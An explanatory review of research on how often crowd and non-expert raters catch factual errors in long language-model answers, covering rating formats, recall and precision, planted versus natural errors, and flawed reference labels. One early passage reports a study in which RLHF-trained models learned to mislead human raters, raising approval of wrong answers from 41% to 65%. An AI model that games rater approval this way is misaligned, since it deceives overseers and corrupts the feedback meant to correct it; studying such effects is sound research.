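# How often non-expert raters detect factual errors in long language-model answers

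## What counts as detecting a factual error, and how is the rate measured?

Large language models answer questions in several paragraphs of fluent prose, and some of their statements are false. The companies that build these models pay people to judge the answers, and use the judgements to compare models and to train them. Many of these raters have no professional training in the subject of the answers they judge. Researchers have tried to measure how many false statements such raters notice, but the figures are hard to compare because the studies set different tasks, count different things as errors and rely on different people to decide what the errors were.

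### Who rates the answers, and what happens to the ratings

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to describe how OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real users' conversations with ChatGPT. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques candidate answers. Under one of the instruction guides, an excellent answer gives "helpful and accurate assistance" and is also clear, natural and suitably warm, so the rating combines accuracy with other qualities. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Google does not publish the size of its own workforce, but The Nation (2025) reported an organiser's estimate of up to 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contracting firms.

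Researchers often recruit crowd raters, who take jobs through an online platform such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk and are not selected for knowledge of the subject. Domain experts have professional or research training in the subject. Company contractors may fall between the two, since they follow company guidelines and can gain practice that participants in a one-hour experiment lack. Detection rates from experiments are therefore a proxy for the rates inside companies.

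A missed error matters more once the ratings become training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human ratings, train a second model to predict them, and then adjust the language model until the second model predicts high ratings for its answers. A false statement that raters overlook is not penalized at any of these steps. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed the consequence in small models of the time. After training, raters approved more answers although correctness barely rose, and in one question-answering test the share of wrong answers they accepted went from 41% to 65%.

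Raters also work fast. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) paid 420 crowd raters about $13.20 an hour to compare pairs of answers, each around 250 words long, on seven criteria such as coverage and coherence. Their summary gives about 0.6 minutes per judgement on a single criterion, but their account of the questionnaire implies less. Raters spent an average of 25 minutes on 15 pairs with seven questions each, which is about 14 seconds per question, or 1 minute 40 seconds per pair. Reading both answers in that time would require a pace of 300 words a minute and leave no time for the questions. The researchers excluded factual correctness from the criteria because judging it requires a close comparison of the answer with its sources. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union and advocacy report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on data workers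 in the United States, also lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among their working conditions.

### Four rating tasks

When raters choose the better of two answers, they don't record a judgment on any particular statement. If both answers give the same wrong date, a rater can pick the better one without noticing the date, and a rater who does notice an error may still prefer the answer that contains it because the rest is more useful. Developers and researchers like the format because raters agree more when they compare answers. Gienapp and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. After they corrected for the least competent raters, alpha was 0.41 for comparisons and 0.21 when raters scored answers one at a time.

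People who rate a whole answer for accuracy are judging its truth, but they give one score to dozens of statements. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers, rather than crowd workers, score chatbot answers to medical questions on a three-point accuracy scale. The correlation between an answer's score and the percentage of its sections that contained an error was −0.39, where −1 would mean that scores fell in strict proportion as that percentage rose. Most answers that had three or more sections and received the top score contained an error in at least one section, so a person can evidently approve a whole answer and be wrong about parts of it.

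Raters asked to mark faulty passages must notice that something is wrong and also say where. Cecil and Freedman split answers at line breaks, into about eight sections each, while other datasets are labeled sentence by sentence. Marking passages comes closest to what an ordinary reader faces, because nothing in the text shows where an error might be.

Raters who judge one sentence or claim at a time don't have to search a long answer for errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave crud raters single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and let them research each one online. The raters checked about 25 sentences an hour, so a 20-sentence answer would take one person about 48 minutes. The study used sentences because good reference labels were easier to collect for them than for whole answers. Many automated systems check even smaller units. They split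 a text into atomic claims, each a short statement of one fact, then look for evidence and give a verdict on each.

The sentence task measures whether people can answer a question that someone else has already raised, so a high score is weak evidence of how many errors the same person would find unprompted in a page of text.

### False, unsupported and disputed statements

Jain and colleagues let raters label a sentence "Inaccurate", "Unsupported", "Disputed" or "Accurate", then counted the first three as inaccurate. The merged labels cover different situations. "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1942" is false, since reliable sources give 1932. A claim about what the chief engineer ate on the morning of the opening is unsupported if no source mentions it, though it could be true. A statement is disputed when reputable sources disagree about it, as they do over whether moderate drinking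 protects the heart.

The detection rate depends on what counts as an error. Suppose an answer contains four false sentences, four unsupported ones and two disputed ones, and a rater catches only the false ones. The rater has found 100% of the errors if only false sentences count, but 40% if all three kinds do. The written rules do not always settle which definition applies. Jain and colleagues told raters that a claim is accurate "if no reputable contradictory evidence exists". An invented detail that no source contradicts would be accurate under that rule, but a careful rater could just as well choose "Unsupported", which would put the sentence in the inaccurate group.

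Some datasets record whether a statement is consistent with a supplied text, rather than whether it is true. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) studied labels of this kind. Under such a rule, a true statement can fail because the source does not mention it, and a false statement passes if the source contains it. Cecil and Freedman used a broad definition of error, also counting a section as faulty if it conveyed the wrong degree of certainty, risk or urgency.

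### Recall, precision, accuracy and base rate

Once researchers have fixed the unit and the definition, they need reference labels, the verdicts that they treat as correct. Each of a rater's verdicts is then one of four things. A *hit* is an error that the rater flags, and a *miss* is an error that the rater lets through. A *false alarm* is a true statement that the rater flags, and a *correct pass* is a true statement that the rater leaves alone. The usual measures follow from these counts:

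- **recall** (or detection rate) = hits ÷ (hits + misses)
- **precision** = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)
- **accuracy** = (hits + correct passes) ÷ all items
- **base rate** = (hits + misses) ÷ all items

Recall is the share of errors that the rater found. Precision is the share of the rater's flags that were right. Accuracy is the share of all the rater's verdicts that were right, counting both true and false statements. The base rate is the share of items that contain an error, so it describes the material, not the rater.

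Take an answer of 100 sentences, 10 of which contain an error, and three raters with very different habits.

| Rater | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0% | undefined |
| Flags 12 sentences, 6 of them rightly | 6 | 6 | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Flags every sentence | 10 | 90 | 10% | 100% | 10% |

If 10% of the claims in an answer are false, a rater who flags nothing is 90% accurate but detects no errors. A rater who finds more than half of the errors has the same accuracy if they also flag an equal number of correct claims. Accuracy therefore can't stand in for a detection rate when errors are rare. Recall, the share of errors that a rater flags, needs to be reported with precision or a false-alarm count, because anyone can reach 100% recall by flagging everything.

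Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of sentences that are false. The second rater catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 6 of 90 true sentences, or 6.7%. At the same rates, precision would be 90% in a text where half the sentences were false, but about 8% in a text where one in a hundred was, because false alarms would far outnumber correct flags. An experimenter who fills the test material with errors will therefore report higher precision than the same raters would achieve on ordinary answers.

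Recall also depends on whether the unit is the whole answer or the individual error. If a reader has a 20% chance of noticing any given error, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one in an answer with ten errors is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Recall is therefore 89% if a hit means recognising that the answer contains an error, but 20% if it means finding a specific error.

Studies also use different names for the same outcome. Wen and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong answer that a rater accepted, which is a miss in the terms above. The rise they report in the false positive rate, from 41% to 65%, equals a fall in recall from 59% to 35%, measured over whole answers.

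### Planted errors and natural errors

Recall is the number of errors raters find divided by the total number of errors, so experimenters need to know where all the errors are. They can arrange this by planting errors, which means deliberately adding false statements to an answer. They then count how many of these the raters mark. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes, which would raise or lower the detection rate.

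Planted errors are better for measuring recall than precision, because the rest of the answer is usually still written by a model and may contain other errors. When a rater flags a sentence that the experimenter did not change, only a further check can show whether the flag is a false alarm or a real discovery. A model told to plant an error may also fail to do so. Cecil and Freedman obtained 140 of their 541 answers by instructing GPT-4.1 to insert a factual error. In 35 sections where they therefore expected an error, nobody had marked one. They had to send those sections to further reviewers to find out whether the readers had missed the error or the model had failed to produce a real one.

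Natural errors, which a model produces without being asked to, avoid the problem of realism because they are the errors raters meet in their actual work. But nobody has a list of them in advance, so the reference labels have to come from people or systems that check the answers, and these can miss errors too.

### When the reference labels are incomplete

In the earlier example of a 100-sentence answer, suppose the reference readers missed another 10 errors that are harder to see than the 10 known ones. A hurried rater flags 8 of the known errors and nothing else. A thorough detector flags 9 of the known errors and 9 of the missed ones, but also wrongly flags 2 true sentences.

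| Checker | Recall against the 10 known errors | Recall against all 20 | Precision against the 10 known errors | Precision against all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried rater | 80% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Thorough detector | 90% | 90% | 45% | 90% |

Against the incomplete labels, the rater's measured recall is twice the true figure, and more than half of the detector's flags appear to be false alarms, although nine in ten were right. The accuracy ranking is also wrong. The rater scores 98% and the detector 88% against the incomplete labels, but against the full list the rater scores 88% and the detector 96%.

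Errors missing from the reference inflate the rater's recall because the rater and the reference readers overlook the same difficult errors. They don't change the detector's recall, since the detector finds the listed and missing errors equally well. An incomplete reference therefore overstates a checker's recall to the extent that the checker misses the same errors as whoever wrote the labels. This overlap seems likely when both are people reading the same text quickly.

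The most extreme effect on precision in real data is in Cecil and Freedman's medical answers, where an LLM judge (a language model prompted to check whether a passage contains an error) had a precision of 2% or 90% depending on the reference labels. They also tested MedExpert, an existing dataset in which annotators had marked errors in chatbot answers about pregnancy and mental health. Medical experts reviewed sections that the LLM judge flagged but the published labels treated as correct, and found an error in 78% of them. This probably overstates the gaps in MedExpert's labels somewhat, because the reviewers saw the judge's comments and used a broader definition of error than the original annotators, who were concerned with clinical harm.

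The common remedy is adjudication, a second review that decides between conflicting labels from first-pass annotation. It helps only where some rater or system has raised a doubt, so the resulting reference favours the checkers that contributed to it. Cecil and Freedman ran the same LLM judge nine more times without sending its new flags to reviewers, and its median precision dropped from 90% to about 82%. Some of the new flags may have been correct, but they counted as false alarms because no reviewer had looked at them.

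Reference labels can also be wrong. Nahum and colleagues had several language models relabel samples from four datasets, and two of the researchers then reviewed every case where the models' combined label differed from the original. They found that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were mistaken. With corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, and one smaller model fell from second place to eighth out of nine. The method partly determined the direction of the change, because the researchers reviewed only the cases where the labels differed. Each correction therefore moved a label towards the models' combined label, and any mistake that the models shared with the original annotators remained. The finding that some published labels are wrong is still well supported.

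### Why agreement is not correctness

Researchers often report how often raters agree as a sign that the labels are sound. Raw percentages are misleading because raters who mostly choose the same label will often agree by chance. Statistics such as kappa correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Nahum and colleagues asked three Mechanical Turk raters per item whether a passage was consistent with its source. The raters agreed 60.5% of the time, but kappa was only 0.07, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement.

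Low agreement suggests that at least some of the raters are wrong. High agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right, since two people who flag nothing agree perfectly and detect nothing. In Cecil and Freedman's data, the first-pass annotators were unanimous on 1,339 of 1,741 sections (77%). They agreed that there was an error in only six of those sections and that there was none in the rest. Later reviewers found errors in many of the sections the annotators had passed.

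The same caution applies to the people who write the reference labels. Jain and colleagues used the majority verdict of three raters with special training in fact-checking, and found the labels very accurate when they manually reviewed a sample themselves. A majority verdict protects against one rater's mistake, but if two of the three accept a false sentence because they rely on the same mistaken web page, the sentence is labeled accurate and a rater who correctly rejects it is marked wrong.

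## How many planted errors do crowd raters notice?

Readers without training in the subject have caught between about 15% and 57% of the errors that researchers planted in language-model answers. The lowest figure comes from learners who were busy with another task. The highest comes from crowd raters who judged two or three sentences at a time and had been warned that the text might be wrong. An earlier experiment used somewhat longer answers but asked raters only which of two answers was better, so it produced win rates but no detection rate.

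### Choosing between a correct answer and a flawed one

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress. They left out mathematics, coding and creative writing so that an ordinary reader could judge every answer. Six versions were about 100 words long and six about 50. At each length, one version was correct and three contained factual errors: one minor error, about three minor errors, or about three major ones. The other two were factually correct but imitated the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner. GPT-4 sometimes left out errors it was told to include, so Wu and Aji read every answer and edited where necessary.

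The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The answer about stress with minor errors recommended ten hours of sleep and meditation with a made-up professional called John Zen. The one with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Raters could doubt that advice without looking anything up. If the other major errors were as blatant, a rater who missed them was probably not reading closely.

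The crowd raters were 377 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, all with more than 5,000 completed assignments and a success rate of at least 99%. They saw a question with two answers side by side, then picked the better answer or declared a tie. They could submit after 20 seconds, which is enough time to read only half of two 100-word answers at 300 words a minute. Every pair of versions appeared in both orders, which made 5,280 comparisons. Each rater gave an average of 14 verdicts, so each comparison received about one.

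Wu and Aji also recruited 20 people they call experts. All held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but Wu and Aji did not choose them for knowledge of the subjects in the questions, so "graduates" describes them better. They judged a sample of 200 comparisons and took about two minutes over each. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, also acted as judges. Wu and Aji added Claude-1 in case GPT-4 favoured its own text.

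### From Elo ratings to win rates

Wu and Aji summarised the verdicts as Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Each version of the answer starts at 1,000 points. When one version beats another it gains points and the loser drops the same number, with a larger transfer if the result was unexpected. The expected score of version A against version B is:

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

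Two versions with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a version that leads by 400 points has an expected score of 0.91. After each comparison, a version's rating changes by 32 × (actual score − expected score), where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Beating an equally rated version therefore adds 16 points. The final ratings depend partly on the order of the comparisons, so Wu and Aji ran the calculation 10,000 times in random orders to reduce that effect.

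The same formula converts a pair of final ratings into an expected win rate, with a tie counted as half a win. Crowd raters' ratings were 1091 for the correct 100-word answer and 1025 for the 100-word answer with several major errors. With that 66-point difference, the correct answer would win about 59% of the time. The graduates' ratings were 1162 and 892, which gives 83%, and GPT-4's were 1482 and 861, which gives 97%. The table gives win rates for some of the other versions.

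| Opponent of the correct 100-word answer | Crowd raters | Graduates | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words, one minor factual error | 52% | 54% | 60% | 58% |
| 100 words, about three minor factual errors | 58% | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| 100 words, about three major factual errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| 100 words, grammatical mistakes only | 61% | 58% | 98% | 92% |
| 50 words, correct | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |

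The graduates distinguished answers with three minor errors from answers with three major ones, but crowd raters hardly did. Crowd raters also penalised short answers more than false ones. By their ratings, a 100-word answer with several major errors would beat a correct 50-word answer 58% of the time, compared with 31% by the graduates' ratings.

The comparison between the two groups is less reliable than it looks in the table. The graduates compared each version about 33 times, against 880 times for the crowd raters, so the graduates' ratings are noisier. After so few comparisons, those ratings may also not have moved the full distance from the starting value of 1,000, in which case the true gap between the groups is wider. The graduates also spent much longer on each pair than the crowd raters had to, so their better results could come from time and care as much as from education.

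These percentages don't measure how often judges notice errors, because a judge can notice an error and still choose the answer. In GPT-4's explanations of its verdicts, Wu and Aji found cases where it had identified factual errors in an answer but still chose that answer over a short correct one.

Converting a win rate into a detection rate requires assuming that raters always choose the correct answer when they notice an error, and otherwise choose either answer with equal probability. Crowd raters' 59% would then mean that they noticed an error in 19% of comparisons, and graduates' 83% would mean that they did so in 65%. These figures are only a rough guide, because raters also have other reasons for their choices. When both answers were correct, crowd raters preferred the longer one 67% of the time.

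### Asking about accuracy alone

To test whether crowd raters saw the errors but cared more about length and detail, Wu and Aji asked them separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, correct short answers received an Elo rating of 963 from crowd raters, and short answers with several major errors received 955. That difference means the correct answer would win 51% of the time. Short answers with minor errors scored 978, slightly above the correct ones.

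Length also affected the crowd raters' verdicts on accuracy. Among answers without planted errors, they rated long ones at 1056, which implies a 63% win rate over short ones. Many raters seem to have judged by the amount of detail instead of checking the facts, or to have given much the same verdict whatever the question was.

The separate question about accuracy did help GPT-4. In the overall comparison, GPT-4 had rated long answers with several minor errors above correct short answers (1206 to 1096). On accuracy alone, it rated the short answers higher (1158 to 993). Since a 2023 model could detect the errors from the text, the crowd raters' result can't be explained by the errors being impossible to spot.

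Wu and Aji's evidence supports the conclusion that quick comparisons by Mechanical Turk workers contain very little information about factual accuracy. That is narrower than their heading for this part of the paper, "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!" The experiment can't show whether the same workers would have done better with more time, or with an instruction to look for errors.

### Judging one short answer at a time

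*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) measured detection directly. The researchers recruited 419 crowd raters on Prolific because its workers tend to be more attentive than those on Mechanical Turk. For each of 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 wrote a genuine answer and then two fabricated versions, all two or three sentences long. The researchers checked the genuine answers against reliable sources.

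Each participant read answers to 18 different questions. Six answers were genuine, six contained a minor fabrication, and six contained a major one. For a question about how Napoleon's height compared with that of other men of his time, the genuine answer gave his height as 5 feet 6.5 inches, the minor fabrication gave it as 5 feet 4, and the major fabrication gave it as 7 feet 2. Participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). The researchers counted a fabrication as detected if the participant rated the answer 1 or 2. A 3 meant "unsure" and counted as a miss.

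About half of the participants saw a warning with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."

| Answer | Warning | Mean rating | Rated inaccurate | Unsure | Rated accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | no | 3.98 | 9% | 19% | 72% |
| Genuine | yes | 4.00 | 8% | 20% | 72% |
| Minor fabrication | no | 3.29 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Minor fabrication | yes | 3.13 | 32% | 22% | 46% |
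| Major fabrication | no | 2.56 | 48% | 24% | 27% |
| Major fabrication | yes | 2.30 | 57% | 20% | 23% |

Without a warning, participants detected 25% of the minor fabrications and 48% of the major ones. They rated half of the minor fabrications as accurate. The warning raised detection by about 6 percentage points for minor fabrications and 9 for major ones. It did not significantly change the ratings of genuine answers, so participants were not just more suspicious of everything.

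The participants could tell true from false to some extent, but they were reluctant to call an answer inaccurate. They gave only 9% of the genuine answers a 1 or a 2, whereas someone who picked one of the five ratings at random would do so 40% of the time. Nahar and colleagues describe detection as near or below chance because they compare it with that 40%. This comparison is too harsh on the participants because it ignores how rarely they rejected genuine answers.

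Two thirds of the answers in the experiment were fabricated, so about 90% of the participants' flags were right. If one answer in ten contained a minor fabrication and the rest were genuine, about a quarter of the flags would be right, assuming participants flagged each kind of answer at the same rate as in the experiment.

The researchers provided no search tool. Participants worked online and could have opened another tab, but they spent only about 13 minutes on the 18 answers, or 43 seconds each, which left little time to look things up. The detection rates therefore mostly reflect what people already knew or found implausible. The choice of questions probably made the errors harder to notice than usual. For example, a false statement that Napoleon was only 5 feet 4 agrees with the popular belief that he was short, so people who held that belief would be less likely to notice the error.

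Participants could also like, dislike or share an answer using buttons modeled on ChatGPT's feedback buttons. Without a warning, they liked 71% of genuine answers, 55% of those with minor fabrications and 36% of those with major ones. The warning increased dislikes of fabricated answers but did not significantly reduce likes. A developer who trained a model on these clicks would still reward many false answers, although less often than true ones.

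### Fabrications by newer models, with search results on screen

In a second experiment with TruthfulQA questions (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Catch Me if You Search*), GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote the genuine and fabricated answers. The 560 crowd raters on Prolific each judged nine answers of two or three sentences. One group saw only the answers, a second group also saw Google's top three results for the question, and a third ran a search themselves using a pre-filled query.

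The researchers reported mean accuracy ratings but not detection rates. Among participants without search results, the mean rating for genuine answers was 3.98, the same as in the first experiment, but it rose from 3.29 to 3.66 for minor fabrications and from 2.56 to 3.01 for major ones. The wording of the instructions to the models had also changed, so the newer models may not fully explain the rise. Still, the result casts some doubt on the 2024 paper's prediction that models such as GPT-4 would be unlikely to write much more convincing fabrications than GPT-3.5.

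Search results lowered the ratings of fabricated answers in both groups that had them. Minor fabrications fell to 3.37 with supplied results and 3.42 with participants' own searches, while major ones fell to 2.65 and 2.63. But minor fabrications still scored above the midpoint of the scale, even though the correct answer appeared somewhere in about 91% of the sets of results. Some participants in the third group, who ran their own searches, may not have searched properly, since a third of the screenshots they had to upload were unusable. Poor searching can't explain the ratings in the second group, who were given the search results.

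### Noticing errors while doing something else

In both of those experiments, every answer came with a question about its accuracy. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied people who had to notice errors without being asked about each answer. They built a chatbot to help people learn introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants were college students and adult learners, not crowd raters hired to check text. They worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines. They could report a problem using a button under every reply, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

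*Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), the university's own account of the study, reports that learners had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Learners could have noticed an error without reporting it, so the share noticed may have been higher, but the practice results suggest it was not much higher. Learners who met errors got 25% to 30% of the affected problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for learners whose chatbot made no errors. Learners who noticed the errors would presumably have avoided at least some of that loss.

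Some learners said they checked a reply only when it conflicted with what they already believed. This works poorly for beginners, who may have no relevant beliefs. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, and participants who trusted it less reported its errors more often. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, a study of mathematics tutoring, learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising inaccurate feedback. Learners still made progress even when all the feedback was wrong, apparently because they detected inaccuracies and spent more time on the feedback. Constant errors may be easier to notice than occasional ones, which would make a test full of planted errors a poor guide to how often people notice errors in ordinary reading.

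In a follow-up experiment reported in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), learners detected more errors involving logical fallacies when the chatbot wrote less. They did not consult other resources more often, so they probably caught more errors by reading the replies more closely. If length affects crowd raters in the same way, the 25% and 48% that Nahar and colleagues measured on two or three sentences are probably too high for logical fallacies in an answer of several paragraphs.

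## How many naturally occurring errors does a first reading catch?

In Cecil and Freedman's September 2026 study of medical chatbot answers, a single reader caught about one faulty section in five. Annotators checked the answers section by section. Doctors and fact-checkers then reviewed sections that showed some sign of an error, usually a flag from an annotator or a language model. The annotators were medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers, all employed by the project or collaborating with it, rather than crowd raters.

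### The answers and their first readers

The questions were about cystic fibrosis and infectious diseases in children, including some about costs or how to find a doctor. A language model drafted them, and a researcher picked the ones that seemed realistic. Two fairly small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 32B, wrote 401 of the 541 answers without any instruction to make mistakes. GPT-4.1 wrote the other 140 under instructions to insert a factual error. The main results cover all 541 answers together, so they don't measure natural errors alone.

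This mixture may have raised the detection rate. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, argue that errors a model makes on request are easier to detect than the ones it makes by itself. A classifier they trained reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 99.6% on a dataset of requested errors, but only 66% to 69% on datasets of natural ones. This result may not apply to human raters, since the researchers add that the two kinds of error look similar to people. If people also find requested errors easier to detect, the annotators' recall on the natural errors alone was lower than the figures below.

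Cecil and Freedman split the answers at line breaks into 4,377 sections, many of them just headings. For 2,161 sections, every reader said the section contained a claim, and 1,741 of these had at least two readers.

The 20 annotators were eight medical professionals, six students and six AI researchers. They first rated each answer as a whole, then went through it section by section. Students and AI researchers had to find at least one web source they trusted for each answer, and typically used one to three. Medical professionals could rely on what they already knew. All annotators had written guidance to expect many sections, if not most, to be accurate. Students and medical professionals earned an hourly wage and AI researchers a salary, so they had less reason to hurry than crowd raters paid by the task.

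### Who decided which sections were faulty

GPT-5 acted as an LLM judge. It read each section that contained a claim, together with the question and some of the surrounding text, and gave a verdict with a reason of one or two sentences. Cecil and Freedman then selected 834 sections for adjudication:

- 402 sections on which the annotators disagreed
- 389 sections that only the LLM judge had flagged
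- 35 sections where GPT-4.1 should have inserted an error but nobody had flagged one
- 8 sections that annotators had flagged and the LLM judge had passed

Two groups recruited through Prolific each reviewed all 834. The first was 21 general practitioners, who were paid $130 an hour and answered from their own knowledge. The second was 156 people who had passed Prolific's fact-checking test. They were paid about $30 an hour and had to look for evidence from a trusted source. Both groups could see the comments that the annotators or the LLM judge had written about a section, but didn't know which comments came from which.

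The general practitioners found an error in 692 of the 834 sections (83%) and the fact-checkers in 596 (71%). Disagreements within each group left 22 sections undecided among the practitioners and 66 among the fact-checkers. Cecil and Freedman made a separate set of reference labels for each group by combining its verdicts with the sections on which the annotators were unanimous and the LLM judge did not contradict them. The scores below use only sections with at least two annotators.

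Many of the errors were in statements that were otherwise correct. One section, addressed to a parent, listed Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as possible causes of poor fat absorption and greasy stools. The LLM judge marked this as an error because it is true of Crohn's disease but not usually of ulcerative colitis, which affects only the colon. The general practitioner who reviewed the section saw nothing wrong at first, but after reading the judge's explanation wrote "I was initially wrong" and called the error major.

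### What the annotators found

Cecil and Freedman calculated recall by treating each annotator's label on each section as a separate prediction. A recall of 21% therefore means that an annotator who read a faulty section flagged it about one time in five.

| Annotators | Number of people | Recall, practitioners' labels | Recall, fact-checkers' labels | Precision, practitioners' labels | Precision, fact-checkers' labels |
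|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 21% | 20% | 87% | 75% |
| AI researchers | 6 | 37% | 35% | 90% | 75% |
| Students | 6 | 22% | 23% | 89% | 80% |
| Medical professionals | 8 | 12% | 11% | 80% | 65% |

Annotators were usually right when they flagged a section, but their recall was low, and some of the errors they missed were serious. In 35% of their initial verdicts, given before they answered any question about the comments, the general practitioners said the section contained incorrect information that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding. In nearly every section the practitioners reviewed, at least one annotator or the LLM judge had missed the problem.

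The result is close to that of the 2024 experiment by Nahar, Seo and colleagues, in which crowd raters detected 25% of minor fabrications. The similarity may be a coincidence, since those raters judged two- or three-sentence answers on general topics and were not required to look anything up.

Surprisingly, the medical professionals came last. Cecil and Freedman suggest that they may have relied on background knowledge, while the other two groups had to open at least one source. Someone who opens a page on cystic fibrosis to satisfy that rule may notice that its figures differ from the chatbot's. The AI researchers were also working on a related research project, so they may have been more familiar than the others with what chatbot errors look like.

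The study can't separate these explanations, and the ranking is uncertain. The groups read different sections, which were not assigned at random. Of the sections that had more than one annotator, students read 1,695, medical professionals 1,514 and AI researchers 744. The 95% confidence intervals for recall against the practitioners' labels do not overlap (29–44% for AI researchers, 19–26% for students and 9–14% for medical professionals). But those intervals come from resampling the answers, so they reflect chance differences between answers, not between people. With six to eight people in each group, one or two unusually careful or careless members could account for much of the gap.

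### A check that does not depend on the adjudicators

The 21% estimate relies on the general practitioners' verdicts, but the annotators' own labels provide further evidence. Cecil and Freedman counted every pair of annotators who had read the same section. Both members flagged the section in 313 pairs, only one did in 2,045 pairs, and neither did in 10,859. These pairs contain 2,671 flags, of which 626 were shared, so when one annotator flagged a section, the other also flagged it only 23% of the time. Giving every section equal weight, however many people read it, lowers the figure to 21%.

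This share differs from recall for two reasons, which bias it in opposite directions. Some flags are mistaken, and other readers are less likely to repeat those, which makes the share too low. If no two readers ever made the same mistaken flag, the chance that a second reader notices a real error would be between 24% and 31%, depending on which group's precision figure is right. But an error that one person has already noticed is probably easier to see than average, so the share overstates recall for errors in general. A true rate of around a fifth to a quarter fits both calculations.

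### Errors that the reference leaves out, and errors it may add

Adjudicators reviewed a section only if something had raised a doubt about it. They did not review about 1,320 sections that contained claims, nearly all of them because the annotators and the LLM judge had agreed that nothing was wrong. Any errors in those sections count as correct statements. If one in ten of them contained an error, there would be about 130 more errors, and recall would fall from 21% to about 18% for the annotators and from 71% to about 60% for the LLM judge.

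Other features of the study unfairly lower recall, because adjudicators may have seen errors where an annotator could reasonably see none. The guide told annotators they did not need to verify references, but the general practitioners' instructions listed an incorrect or non-existent publication as an example of a minor error. About a fifth of the sections the practitioners judged faulty had a comment about citations. Some annotators reported bad references anyway, but others may have been scored as missing errors because they followed the guide.

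The comments were probably a stronger influence. Each section came with the statement "Some reviewers noticed issues with this excerpt", which primes a reader to expect a problem. Practitioners who found no error, or who said they would need to do research, then had to answer a second question that began, "Assuming the comments are correct". A practitioner who doubted a comment but took that instruction literally would have had to record an error. Practitioners recorded an error in 65% of their initial verdicts and 85% of their verdicts after this step. They could also change an initial answer after seeing the comments, so the 65% may be somewhat high.

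If all the errors added after the comments were spurious, and no annotator had flagged any of them, removing them would raise the annotators' recall from 21% to about 27%. This correction is generous, because comments like the one about ulcerative colitis also helped practitioners see real errors.

The reference labels for individual sections are still uncertain. Pairs of general practitioners reviewing the same section agreed 81% of the time, and pairs of fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Agreement across the two groups was 73%. One answer included the claim that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a bacterial infection spread by ticks, can cause long-term fatigue. A fact-checker searched the websites of major hospitals, found no mention of this and labeled the claim a fabrication. A general practitioner judged it correct, as a possible complication for some people. Such disagreements limit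 what anyone can conclude about a particular section, but the annotators' overall recall is nearly the same whichever group supplies the labels.

### How the LLM judge compares

The LLM judge found far more of the errors than an individual annotator did, with about the same precision or better. Some of its lead comes from how Cecil and Freedman built the reference. Adjudicators reviewed the judge's flags, so a faulty section that only the judge had flagged could enter the reference. A faulty section that the judge and all the annotators had missed could enter only if it was one of the 35 where GPT-4.1 was supposed to insert an error. The nine repeat runs of GPT-5 mentioned earlier show roughly how much this helped the judge. The researchers also ran Gemini 3.5 Flash nine times with the same prompt, and again sent none of the new flags to adjudicators.

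| Checker | Recall, practitioners' labels | Recall, fact-checkers' labels | Precision, practitioners' labels | Precision, fact-checkers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual annotator | 21% | 20% | 87% | 75% |
| GPT-5, the run that contributed flags | 71% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-5, median of nine fresh runs | 67% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, median of nine runs | 59% | 65% | 83% | 81% |

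The fresh GPT-5 runs may still have an advantage, because a model tends to flag the same sections each time and the first run helped decide which errors count. Gemini had less of this advantage but still found nearly three times as many errors as an individual annotator. The prompt also told both models that errors were fairly rare and that they should be very confident before reporting one. A prompt that encouraged suspicion would probably raise recall and lower precision somewhat.

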